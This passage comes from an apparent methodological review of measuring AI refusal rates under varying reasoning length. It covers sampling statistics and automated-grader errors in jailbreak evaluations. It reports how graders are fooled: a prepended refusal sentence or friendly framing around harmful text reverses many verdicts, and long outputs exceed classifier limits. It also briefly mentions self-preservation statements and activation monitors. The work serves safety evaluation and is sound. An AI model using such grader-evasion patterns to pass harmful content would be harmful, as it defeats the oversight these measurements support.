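| Same prompts, 10 rollouts each | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |

Pairing and repetition work much better together than separately. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar pattern on a programming test with 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains in controlled experiments on similar models. Comparing two conditions of one model is a promising case, although ω² would stay large if the intervention's effect varied widely between prompts.

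A team using forced stops can also share traces between the conditions. It generates the first 500 tokens once, closes the reasoning there for the short condition, and lets a copy continue for the long one. Random variation in those first 500 tokens then can't cause a difference between the conditions. Because the two answers share these tokens, their results aren't independent, so the team should calculate one difference per prompt and use the spread of those differences to get the standard error.

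If the team cares only about its 200 prompts, it can leave out ω² and count only the variation between rollouts. It needs ω² to draw conclusions about other prompts of the same kind.

### How often refusals change between runs

Larsen (2026) measured this variation directly in *The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once under each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The experiment did not vary the length of reasoning.

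The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. This flip rate rises with the number of runs, so it isn't the rate at which a single answer is wrong. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, independently in each run, the label has a 64% chance of changing at least once in 20 runs. The flip rate also depends on the set of labels. The average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal.

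Larsen also checked how often a small sample gave the same label as the majority of five answers at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Temperature | One answer | Majority of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the five answers include the ones being checked. The majority label is also a poor measure for a length experiment, because it can miss a change in the refusal rate. If longer reasoning lowered a prompt's refusal rate from 90% to 60%, the majority label would still be a refusal. Larsen's recommendation of three or more answers per prompt is therefore a guide to labelling prompts, and an experiment comparing rates still needs a power calculation.

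At least nine of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than from the model's behaviour. The model gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the grader labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. The same happened for Llama 3.1 8B on only one of 643 prompts. The grader ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

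Lowering the model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. It can change the behaviour being measured. For example, a model that refuses one prompt 55% of the time and another 95% of the time may refuse both every time at temperature zero. In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, temperature zero would also triple the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

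Instability was heavily concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 answers fell below Larsen's threshold of 80% agreement on 89% of the 112 copyright prompts but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A pilot with the team's own prompts and model is therefore a better basis for choosing a sample size than an average flip rate from another study.

### Picking the largest effects

Researchers who resample a trace sentence by sentence often want to know which sentences matter most, but picking the largest estimated effects also favors estimates inflated by chance. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and the model refuses 50% of the time with or without any one of them. If researchers compare 100 rollouts with each sentence to 100 without it, each estimated effect has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest apparent increase in refusals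 will average about 18 points, and the top five will average about 14.

New rollouts solve this problem. The team uses one batch to choose the sentences and another to estimate their effects. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used half of a model's answers to find the tenth of prompts on which it was most vulnerable, and the other half to score those prompts. Macar and colleagues' comparison of insertion methods doesn't depend on such a selection, because random positions gave similar results.

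Reporting only significant results also exaggerates effects. With a standard error of 4.6 points, a difference must exceed 9 points to be significant. If the true effect is 4 points, any significant estimate in the right direction will be more than twice its size.

Testing many positions also produces false positives. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the importance score that Macar and colleagues later used. Its traces for difficult mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences. If no sentence had an effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about seven per trace. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 144 tests, keeping 80% power then takes about two and a half times as many rollouts per position.

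Estimates for neighbouring sentences can also share an error. The refusal rate after one sentence is also the rate before the next, so a team may use the same rollouts for both. If that batch happens to contain too few refusals, the first sentence will appear to lower the refusal rate and the second to raise it. A sharp dip followed by an immediate recovery is therefore a good reason to resample that batch.

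### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

Suppose that in another run of the invented experiment, the refusal rate is 2 points higher in the long condition, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from −7 to 11 points, so longer reasoning could be harmful or quite protective.

To show that an effect is negligible, the team needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the team chooses the largest difference it would consider negligible, for example 5 points in either direction. The effect counts as negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those bounds, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. If the estimated difference is 2 points, one rollout per prompt with different prompts in each condition gives an interval of about −6 to 10, which is too wide to show equivalence. Ten rollouts per prompt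 with the same prompts in both conditions give an interval of −0.4 to 4.4, which is within the bounds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so that no true difference exists. A safety team could run a null test by splitting its short-condition rollouts into two batches and applying its full analysis as if they came from different conditions. If repeated splits produced significant differences much more than 5% of the time, the team's standard errors would be too small.

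### Divergence scores that exceed zero by chance

The importance scores are based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. Sampling errors therefore don't cancel out as they do for a difference in refusal rates, and even a sentence with no effect will usually get a positive score.

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Take two samples of *n* rollouts from the same distribution over *k* outcomes. Outcome *j* has true probability *pⱼ* and makes up shares *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* of the samples. When the shares are close to the true probabilities, the divergence is approximately

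D ≈ ½ × Σ (*aⱼ* − *bⱼ*)² / *pⱼ*.

The expected value of each squared difference is 2*pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)/*n*. Substituting this gives

expected D ≈ Σ (1 − *pⱼ*) / *n* = (*k* − 1) / *n*.

With 100 rollouts in each sample, chance alone gives a score of about 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.05 for six. Without sampling noise, a score of 0.01 would correspond to a shift of about 7 percentage points from an even split between two outcomes.

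Filtering raises the chance level by reducing the number of usable rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues kept only resampled sentences that differed enough in meaning from the original, which can leave far fewer than 100. For samples of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the chance level is approximately ½(*k* − 1)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), or 0.075 with 50 and 100 rollouts and six outcomes.

These figures don't carry over directly to published scores. For example, Macar and colleagues reported scores of about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements, well below the simple chance level of 0.05 for their six categories of answers. Perhaps nearly all the rollouts fell into one category, in which case the approximation fails because it counts only outcomes that occur reasonably often. The calculation may also have pooled rollouts or smoothed the shares to avoid dividing by zero. It is worth checking the code that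 produced scores this small before interpreting them. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

A shuffling test works for any such score. The team pools the two samples, divides them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the score with the same code. The average score over many shuffles estimates the score expected by chance.

### When length changes the spread of outcomes

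Longer reasoning can make answers more or less varied, even if the average hardly changes. *Does Thinking More always Help?* measured this variation in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. After each added "Wait", the researchers sampled several answers from the same trace and calculated their entropy, which is zero when all answers agree. Entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

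The paper explains the rise and fall with a simple model. Answers are points on a line, scattered around the model's typical answer, and the reward is highest at the correct one. If *d* is the distance between the two and *s* is the sum of the variances of the answers and the reward curve, the average reward is

exp(−*d*² / 2*s*) / √(2π*s*).

This is largest when *s* equals *d*². Up to that point, more scatter helps a model whose typical answer is far from the correct one, but it always hurts a model whose typical answer is correct. The paper therefore calls the early gains an illusion, but the higher average accuracy is real even if better reasoning did not cause it.

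The researchers held the trace fixed, so the increase in entropy corresponds to V(continuation) in the layered variance formula. In refusal experiments, sampling one continuation per trace may therefore be enough for ordinary reasoning but inefficient after many forced continuations. A pilot should estimate V(continuation) separately for each condition.

Naturally longer reasoning and higher built-in effort settings can have opposite effects. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took at least 30 samples per question and calculated what share of a model's error came from inconsistency rather than a consistent tendency towards wrong answers. When they split each science question's samples at the median reasoning length, this share was clearly larger in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share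 in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Confounding in the natural traces could explain the difference.

For refusals, a change in spread can badly distort scores based on several attempts. Suppose that with short reasoning, a model always complies with 20 of 200 harmful prompts and never complies with the rest. With long reasoning, it complies 10% of the time on every prompt. The single-attempt attack success rate is 10% in both conditions. If the attacker gets ten attempts per prompt and any success counts, the short condition scores 10% and the long one scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

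Both measures are valid, but the single-attempt rate describes the risk from an average request, while the ten-attempt rate describes the risk from a user who keeps trying. A team should report both, along with the distribution of refusal rates across prompts. It should also keep the number of attempts equal across reasoning lengths. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that a majority vote among several shorter traces was about 22% more accurate than one extended trace with the same total of 16,000 tokens. That result is useful for allocating computing power, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length because the number of attempts also changed.

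### Whether results carry over to retrained models

Even unlimited rollouts are evidence about only the model that produced them. Chang and colleagues tested how much retraining a model changes its refusals. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained, three on each of 25 datasets. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

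For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from separate runs on different data. Repeating a run with the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, apparently because small differences in how the hardware carries out calculations changed the course of training.

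The rankings of attack templates also changed. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with separate runs on the same data. A single model's average vulnerability typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for models trained on the same data. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points.

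Chang and colleagues used small models and did not test reasoning length, so their study does not show how much the effect of length varies between retrained copies. Their 3.44 points are not the error on a length effect, because a model that is unusually easy to attack may be so at both lengths, and its extra vulnerability would then cancel out when the lengths are compared. If the effect of length does vary between copies, the variance formula needs another term, V(model) divided by the number of independently trained models. Extra prompts or rollouts will not reduce this term.

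A company deciding whether to cap the reasoning of one finished model can ignore variation between pretraining runs. A researcher who claims that longer reasoning makes a type of model safer needs to test models from several runs. The researcher should also choose borderline prompts separately for each model, since one model may refuse a prompt half the time while another always refuses it.

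## Automated graders and long outputs

If an automated grader mislabels answers, the measured refusal rates will be wrong. The main danger in a length experiment is differential grading error, which means that the grader's error rate differs between conditions. If the grader misses more harmful answers when the text is long, longer reasoning can seem to make a model safer. Running more rollouts makes this false result more precise but does not correct it.

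### Keyword lists, classifiers and prompted models

The simplest grader searches each answer for a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and counts any answer without them as compliance. A trained classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or the classifier that accompanies the HarmBench prompts, is a model fine-tuned on labelled answers. A prompted grader is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the answer and written instructions for labelling it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested models with harmful requests. Classifiers were used in 51% of them, prompted graders in 46%, keyword lists in 18% and human annotators in 17%.

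Automated graders measure somewhat different things. A keyword list detects refusals, so it counts an evasive or useless answer as compliance. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a keyword grader gave much higher attack success rates than three models prompted to act as graders. Its agreement with them was only 0.07 to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

How a prompted grader labels unclear cases depends on its instructions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its grader to label a response "not a refusal" if it refuses but also gives useful content, or if it is garbled and doesn't clearly refuse. These rules may be reasonable for measuring refusal, but if forced continuation garbled some answers, they would make the model appear less safe.

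### From error rates to a faked effect

Let *p* be the true share of answers that comply with a harmful request. The hit rate *s* is the share of compliant answers that the grader labels as compliance, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of all other answers that it labels the same way. The grader correctly flags a share *sp* of all answers and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*), so the measured compliance rate is

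*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose that in the invented experiment, longer reasoning leads the model to write longer answers. The grader has a false-alarm rate of 5% in both conditions, but its hit rate falls from 90% on the short answers to 60% on the long ones.

| Effect of longer reasoning | True compliance, short | True compliance, long | Measured, short | Measured, long |
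|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| 10 points more compliance | 20% | 30% | 22% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the team reports a 6-point gain in safety that doesn't exist. In the second, it reports almost none of a 10-point loss in safety.

If true compliance is the same in both conditions, the size of the faked effect is

*p* × (change in *s*) + (1 − *p*) × (change in *f*).

If a model complies with 20% of requests, a 30-point fall in the grader's hit rate lowers measured compliance by 6 points, and a 10-point rise in its false-alarm rate raises measured compliance by 8 points. If the model complies with only 5%, the same changes lower it by 1.5 points and raise it by 9.5. False alarms are therefore the greater concern for a model that refuses nearly everything.

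If a model continues its reasoning in the answer after a forced stop, the short reasoning condition can have the longer answers. The hit rates in the example would then be swapped between conditions. Measured compliance would be 16% after short reasoning and 22% after long reasoning, so longer reasoning would look harmful.

The correction works only with each condition's own error rates. For the long condition in the first row, (16 − 5) / (60 − 5) gives the true rate of 20%. If the team instead used an average hit rate of 75% for both conditions, it would get 24.3% for the short one and 15.7% for the long one, enlarging the spurious effect from 6 points to 8.6.

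### Text beyond the input limit

While testing safety filters for models that accept images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Blind, Not Weak*) measured how often the models' answers were too long to be graded by the HarmBench classifier. The classifier can read 2,048 tokens, including about 326 for its instructions. Of 100 hand-labelled answers, 15 didn't fit in the remaining space. Among 40,000 stored answers, 8.6% were too long, and the share reached 27.7% for one family of attacks, whose answers tended to be long and full of symbols.

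None of their conditions varied the length of reasoning, but the limit would seriously distort the results of an experiment that did so and graded traces and answers together. Suppose the classifier received only the first 1,700 tokens of each output. In the short condition, it would get the 500-token trace and up to 1,200 tokens of the answer. In the long condition, it would get only reasoning, because the trace would fill the limit.

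Excluding overlong answers is also risky, because they differ from the rest. In the family of attacks with the most overlong answers, even GPT-5 mini, the prompted grader that Zhang and colleagues used for their main results, agreed less with the human labels (a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.68 overall). Most disagreements were over answers that restated the request without carrying it out.

The model's output limit can also cut off an answer, which makes it hard for even people to label. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studied whether models change correct answers under pressure from the user. Four annotators labelled 48 responses, ten of which had run into the output limit. Agreement between pairs of annotators (average kappa) was 0.63 on the complete responses and 0.14 on the ones that were cut off. For one small model, the share of responses cut off ranged from 21% to about 90% across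 conditions. The paper warns that the rule for scoring these responses could therefore create what looks like an effect of the conditions.

Automated graders don't reliably penalise a missing ending. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared how five prompted graders scored 35 cut-off answers and 365 whole ones from an AI dental hygiene coach. One of the graders, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the cut-off answers a slightly higher average score for completeness, 0.81 against 0.78.

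### Harmful passages in long text

A grader can also miss harmful content within its input limit. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built numbered lists of harmful and harmless sentences, mostly from social media. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to identify the harmful sentences by number, in lists that were 600 to 6,000 tokens long in the main tests. When the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most often when they were at the beginning and least often when they were at the end. The models often estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but picked the wrong ones.

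This suggests that a grader's hit rate may fall when an answer opens with pages of harmless background and gives the dangerous details last. However, a grader only needs to notice one harmful passage to flag an answer. If it has an independent 50% chance of noticing each of five passages, it will notice at least one 97% of the time. Long answers that contain more harmful material could therefore be easier to flag. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also used unrelated sentences and small models, so their results show that length can matter but don't provide an error rate for current graders on real answers.

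In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that existing graders lose information when the prompt contains a long document. For example, a grader might flag an answer that repeats attack methods from the document in order to explain defences against them. The documents in their study averaged 5,424 words, and each came with an instruction that might lead to an unsafe answer. In their own grader, one prompted model lists the risks in the instruction, another summarises the document and a third judges the answer. This grader was right 92% of the time on their test set. The study concerns long context, so it doesn't show how graders handle long answers to short prompts.

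### More text, more false alarms

The most direct evidence about length concerns false alarms. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that monitor a model's internal activity while it writes and raise an alarm when a risk score crosses a threshold. They sorted safe responses from three models into five equal groups by length. On one of two datasets, most false alarms from both detectors fell in the longest group. The other dataset showed no consistent pattern.

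Their explanation is that a longer response gives a detector more chances to cross the threshold. In their own detector, each token *i* adds a small risk *hᵢ*, and the total after *t* tokens is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₜ*).

The total risk across a response's tokens can never fall as the response gets longer. If every token of a harmless response carried a risk of 0.0005, the total would be about 10% after 200 tokens and would pass 50% after 1,386. A grader with a 50% threshold would then flag the response purely because of its length.

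An overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in long responses. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and half of these false alarms fall in the longest fifth. Its false-alarm rate is then 12.5% in that group and about 3% elsewhere. If the true compliance rate is 20% in both groups and the detector catches the same share of compliant responses in each, the longest group would show a spurious increase in measured compliance of about 7.5 percentage points over the rest.

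Neither of these detectors reads text, so the pattern may not apply to a grader that reads a whole answer and gives one verdict. It should apply to a common workaround for input limits, in which software splits a long answer into chunks and flags the answer if the grader flags any chunk. If the false-alarm rate is 3% per chunk and errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 3% for a one-chunk refusal and 17% for a six-chunk refusal.

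### Mixed answers and visible reasoning

A long answer has more room to include both a refusal and help. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for prompts in Bangla, two automated graders judged 24,267 responses. They agreed in 81.9% of cases on whether the model had behaved correctly, but in only 48.2% on whether it had complied. Most of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the compliance label when a response was partial or redirected the user.

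Graders can handle mixed answers by scoring their attitude and usefulness separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) does this on two scales from 0 to 2. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it gets a low score for legitimising the behaviour and a high one for enabling it. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so the condemnation doesn't cancel out the instructions.

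Many prompted graders let a refusal override what follows it. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful responses that graders had labelled correctly and added harmless text without changing the harmful part. A single refusal sentence at the front reversed 39% to 88% of the verdicts of three small prompted models. A friendly introduction and ending without a refusal reversed 18% to 69%. Each of these additions reversed only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. The highest figures come from a prompted model that had labelled only 16 harmful responses correctly before the additions. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

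The team should not grade a reasoning trace as if it were the answer, because the trace can mislead the grader about what the model finally did. A model often considers refusing before it decides to help, so its trace may contain a sentence that leads the grader to report a refusal. A trace can also describe a dangerous method in detail before the model refuses, in which case the grader may report compliance. Longer traces have more room for both errors. Harmful content in the trace is a risk if users can see it, but the team should measure it as a separate outcome.

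*SafeChain* (2025) treats the trace and the final answer as separate parts of a response. It compares several graders on responses from six reasoning models to 60 harmful prompts, and recommends Llama Guard as the most robust. But in an earlier test on 200 responses, reported in *JailbreakBench* (2024), the first version of Llama Guard agreed with human labels only 72.0% of the time. The HarmBench classifier reached 78.3%, and JailbreakBench's developers chose a prompted Llama 3 70B instead of either. The best grader for one set of responses may therefore be a poor choice for another. SafeChain's ranking also doesn't establish that Llama Guard is equally accurate on short and long responses.

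### Accuracy studies that did not vary length

Several larger studies show how unreliable graders can be but don't compare short outputs with long ones. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models labelled the same 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the answers. Gemini had labelled 71.6% of the 900 answers as refusals, so a grader that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

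Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 of the 128 answers that the reference labelled as compliance as evasive, and the other 32 as refusals. Many of these answers presented harmful content as fiction or history, and the instructions listed fiction as a typical form of evasion. The reference was also imperfect, labelling about 15% of a sample as compliance where human labellers found 28%. Bin Safi limited outputs to 700 tokens, which leaves little room to study length.

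*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels to examine how graders' errors vary with the attack, the model and the topic, and concludes that graders do only slightly better than chance on average. The researchers first ran a grader called StrongREJECT and had people label only the answers it flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the grader in 1,437 cases, or 22%. This is strong evidence of false alarms, but the labels can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

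The "coin flip" conclusion is also based on an unusually difficult sample, because the selection removed most plain refusals. If 80% of the answers in an ordinary experiment were plain refusals, and a grader labeled those correctly 99% of the time and guessed on the other 20%, its overall accuracy would be 89%. But an effect of reasoning length would probably show up mainly in the answers it guessed on.

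Gao compared graders with human labels for 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The three prompted models flagged 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. Gao cut responses to 512 tokens before giving them to the prompted models, so these results don't measure how well those models grade longer text.

The same classifier performed very differently when Wan and colleagues gave eight graders 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the same attack. The classifier found only 27 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered harmful. The experiment also shows a real case of differential grading error. The annotator found harmful content in 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, respectively,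 because its hit rate was 77% for Llama 2 and 38% for Llama 3. Most of the answers it missed from Llama 3 were misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation classifier erred in the opposite direction, reporting 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals from Llama 3 that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

These errors seem to have been caused by the kind of answer rather than its length, and one person provided the reference labels. But the experiment shows that two common graders can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The same problem could arise when comparing two reasoning lengths if they led to different kinds of answers.

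### Does a constant error matter?

A team might reply that it needs only the difference between two conditions, so an imperfect grader is good enough if it is equally imperfect in both. The formula supports this up to a point. With the same *s* and *f* in both conditions, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

*q*(long) − *q*(short) = (*s* − *f*) × [*p*(long) − *p*(short)].

As long as the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, the measured difference has the correct sign, but it is smaller than the true difference unless the grader is perfect. The table shows how much of a true 10-point difference would remain with the error rates from these studies. The false-alarm rates in Gao's rows follow from the precision, hit rates and accuracy in that study.

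| Grader and source of labels | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | What remains of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Gao | 97% | 16% | 8.1 |
| HarmBench classifier, Wan and colleagues | 56% | 1% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Gao | 65% | 13% | 5.2 |
| MLCommons graders, Maple and colleagues | 84% | 38% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gao | 17% | 1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bin Safi (labels from another model) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

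A team would need at least four times as many answers to detect the same true effect with the MLCommons error rates. If the grader never labels an answer as compliant, no sample is large enough, and the correction formula divides by zero.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons can hold when the grader changes. Zhang and colleagues regraded their stored answers with GPT-5 nano, which was more lenient than GPT-5 mini, and the average attack success rate rose from 16.4% to 20.8%. The three versions of the defence still ranked in the same order under both graders with each of five safety filters. But the two graders come from the same family and could share errors, and the large effects in that study were more likely to survive a change of grader than a difference of a few points between reasoning lengths would be.

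The reply fails if the grader's errors vary with length, and the experiment has to rule that out. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, grades each model relative to a reference model. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this absorbs errors common to all models but not errors that may vary with the length and format of responses. They didn't measure that variation.

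Their figures also show the danger of applying error rates measured on one set of answers to another. On the labelled data, the graders missed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. Across the whole benchmark, they flagged 18.65% of the answers to attack prompts. The correction then gives a violation rate of (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or −42%, which is impossible. At a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the graders would have flagged more than a third of the answers even if all of them had been acceptable, so the rate must have been much lower on the benchmark, perhaps because the labelled answers were harder to judge.

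### Controls for grading error

The most important control is a sample of human labels from each condition. The team doesn't need to estimate *s* and *f* separately. It can draw random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, have people label them, and calculate

*p* = *q* × (share of flagged answers that comply) + (1 − *q*) × (share of unflagged answers that comply).

In the long condition of the first worked example, the grader flags 16% of the answers, and 75% of those comply. Of the 84% it doesn't flag, 9.5% comply. So 12% + 8% = 20% of all answers comply, which is the true rate.

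Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This keeps only the first term of the formula. In the example, the corrected rates are 18% for the short condition and 12% for the long one, so the false 6-point difference remains. Gao notes that the method doesn't correct for harmful answers that the grader misses.

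The number of labels also limits the precision of the corrected difference. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers in each condition, the labels alone contribute a standard error of about 3 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers in the long condition, because each one represents many others. The team should therefore label more unflagged answers than flagged ones, and spread the labels over several length bands within each condition to see whether the grader's error rates change with length. Annotators shouldn't know which condition an answer came from, and they need to see the whole answer, including any part the grader couldn't read.

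To isolate the effect of length on the grader, the team can also take answers that people have already labelled, add increasing amounts of harmless text before or after the harmful content or refusal, and grade them again. Gao's additions were a small version of this test. Any change in the verdicts must come from the added text, since the rest of the answer is the same. The team should try several kinds of text, because a polite introduction may affect a grader differently from the same number of tokens of background information.

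Counting how often the grader uses each label is easy and would have exposed the failure that Bin Safi found. The final rule in that study compares only competent graders, meaning those that agree with the reference more often than a grader that always gave the most common label would. The rule flags a grader that uses a label no more than a third as often as the grader with the second-highest rate for that label, provided that some competent grader uses the label for at least 10% of answers. A length experiment should count labels separately for each condition. If compliance falls by 8 points in the long condition and evasion rises by 8, someone should read the evasive answers before the team reports a gain in safety.

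Grading only the final answer keeps the trace from misleading the grader, but the team needs a rule for runs that have no answer. Bin Safi counted an empty answer as a refusal if the model had refused in its trace. This lowered the share of non-refusals by 0.8 points in the one set of answers for which the study reports the change. The rule could matter more after forced continuation, if more runs end without an answer.

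Experiments also need a rule for answers cut off at the token limit. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) assesses these answers separately, keeps those that are still interpretable, and excludes uncertain or defective ones. Exclusions can distort a comparison if they are more common in one condition. If a team excludes 5% of short-condition answers and 20% of long-condition answers, the true difference in compliance could lie anywhere in a range 25 percentage points wide, depending on how many of the excluded answers would have complied. The team should report how many answers it excluded in each condition, along with what each condition's compliance rate would be if all of them had complied and if none had.

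Using several graders helps most if they are of different kinds. Bin Safi found that four small models from four developers all tended to label compliance as evasion, so a majority vote among them would have repeated the error. Disagreements between graders also show where human labels are most useful. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight graders disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. A team could hand-label all the disputed answers, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that the graders share.

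## Published studies of reasoning length and safety, checked for these errors

Published studies disagree about whether more reasoning makes models safer. Some of the disagreement may come from the different methods used to change the amount of reasoning. The most detailed study is by Ri and colleagues, who conclude that current models make little use of their reasoning when deciding whether to refuse.

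### Cutting traces and forcing an answer

Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers at each point. Four classifiers graded the answers without the traces. When the researchers needed a single label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it one.

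They measured how much the eight answers varied, using what they call continuation variance. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight answers from one shortened trace, continuation variance is the average of 4*q*(1 − *q*) over all the traces. It is 0 when the eight answers always agree and 1 when they always split evenly.

The researchers compared their results with a fair coin. When a model refuses with probability *p* and the experimenter draws *n* answers, the expected value of 4*q*(1 − *q*) is

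4*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 8, this gives 0.875. When Ri and colleagues kept only the first 20% of the trace, the measured value was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as they kept more. They take this as evidence that a short opening fixes the decision and that the model then mostly completes what it has started.

The fair coin is a weak comparison because few prompts have a refusal rate close to 50%. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time whatever its trace contains, the formula gives 0.17. Qwen3-8B refused only about 13% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the expected continuation variance would be at most about 0.29 even if the traces had no influence, and differences between prompts would lower it further. For GPT-OSS-20B, which refused far more often, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.78. The variance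 between complete runs of the same prompt would be a better reference. The researchers could calculate it, because they drew 32 such runs per prompt for another test.

According to the paper's appendix, the model had to give its final answer as soon as its reasoning trace was cut off. Continuation variance therefore measures how consistently a model answers from partial reasoning, and doesn't show how often further reasoning would change the decision.

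Suppose a model always refuses when stopped 20% of the way through its reasoning. If it continues, half of its traces lead firmly to refusal and half to compliance. Continuation variance is zero at both 20% and 100%, although the later reasoning reversed half the decisions. An experimenter could detect these reversals by comparing refusal rates for the same trace at different cuts.

The appendix does report average rates at each cut. In most of the models, keeping more of the trace tended to raise compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. These shifts could come from the additional reasoning or from the abrupt endings of the shorter traces. If the models continued reasoning in their answers after early cuts, as models did in the mathematics experiments described earlier, the true effect of the missing reasoning would be larger than the measured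 one. Ri and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

### Turning reasoning off and forcing more of it

In another test, Ri and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it. They labelled each prompt by the majority of its answers in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both conditions, depending on the model and prompt set.

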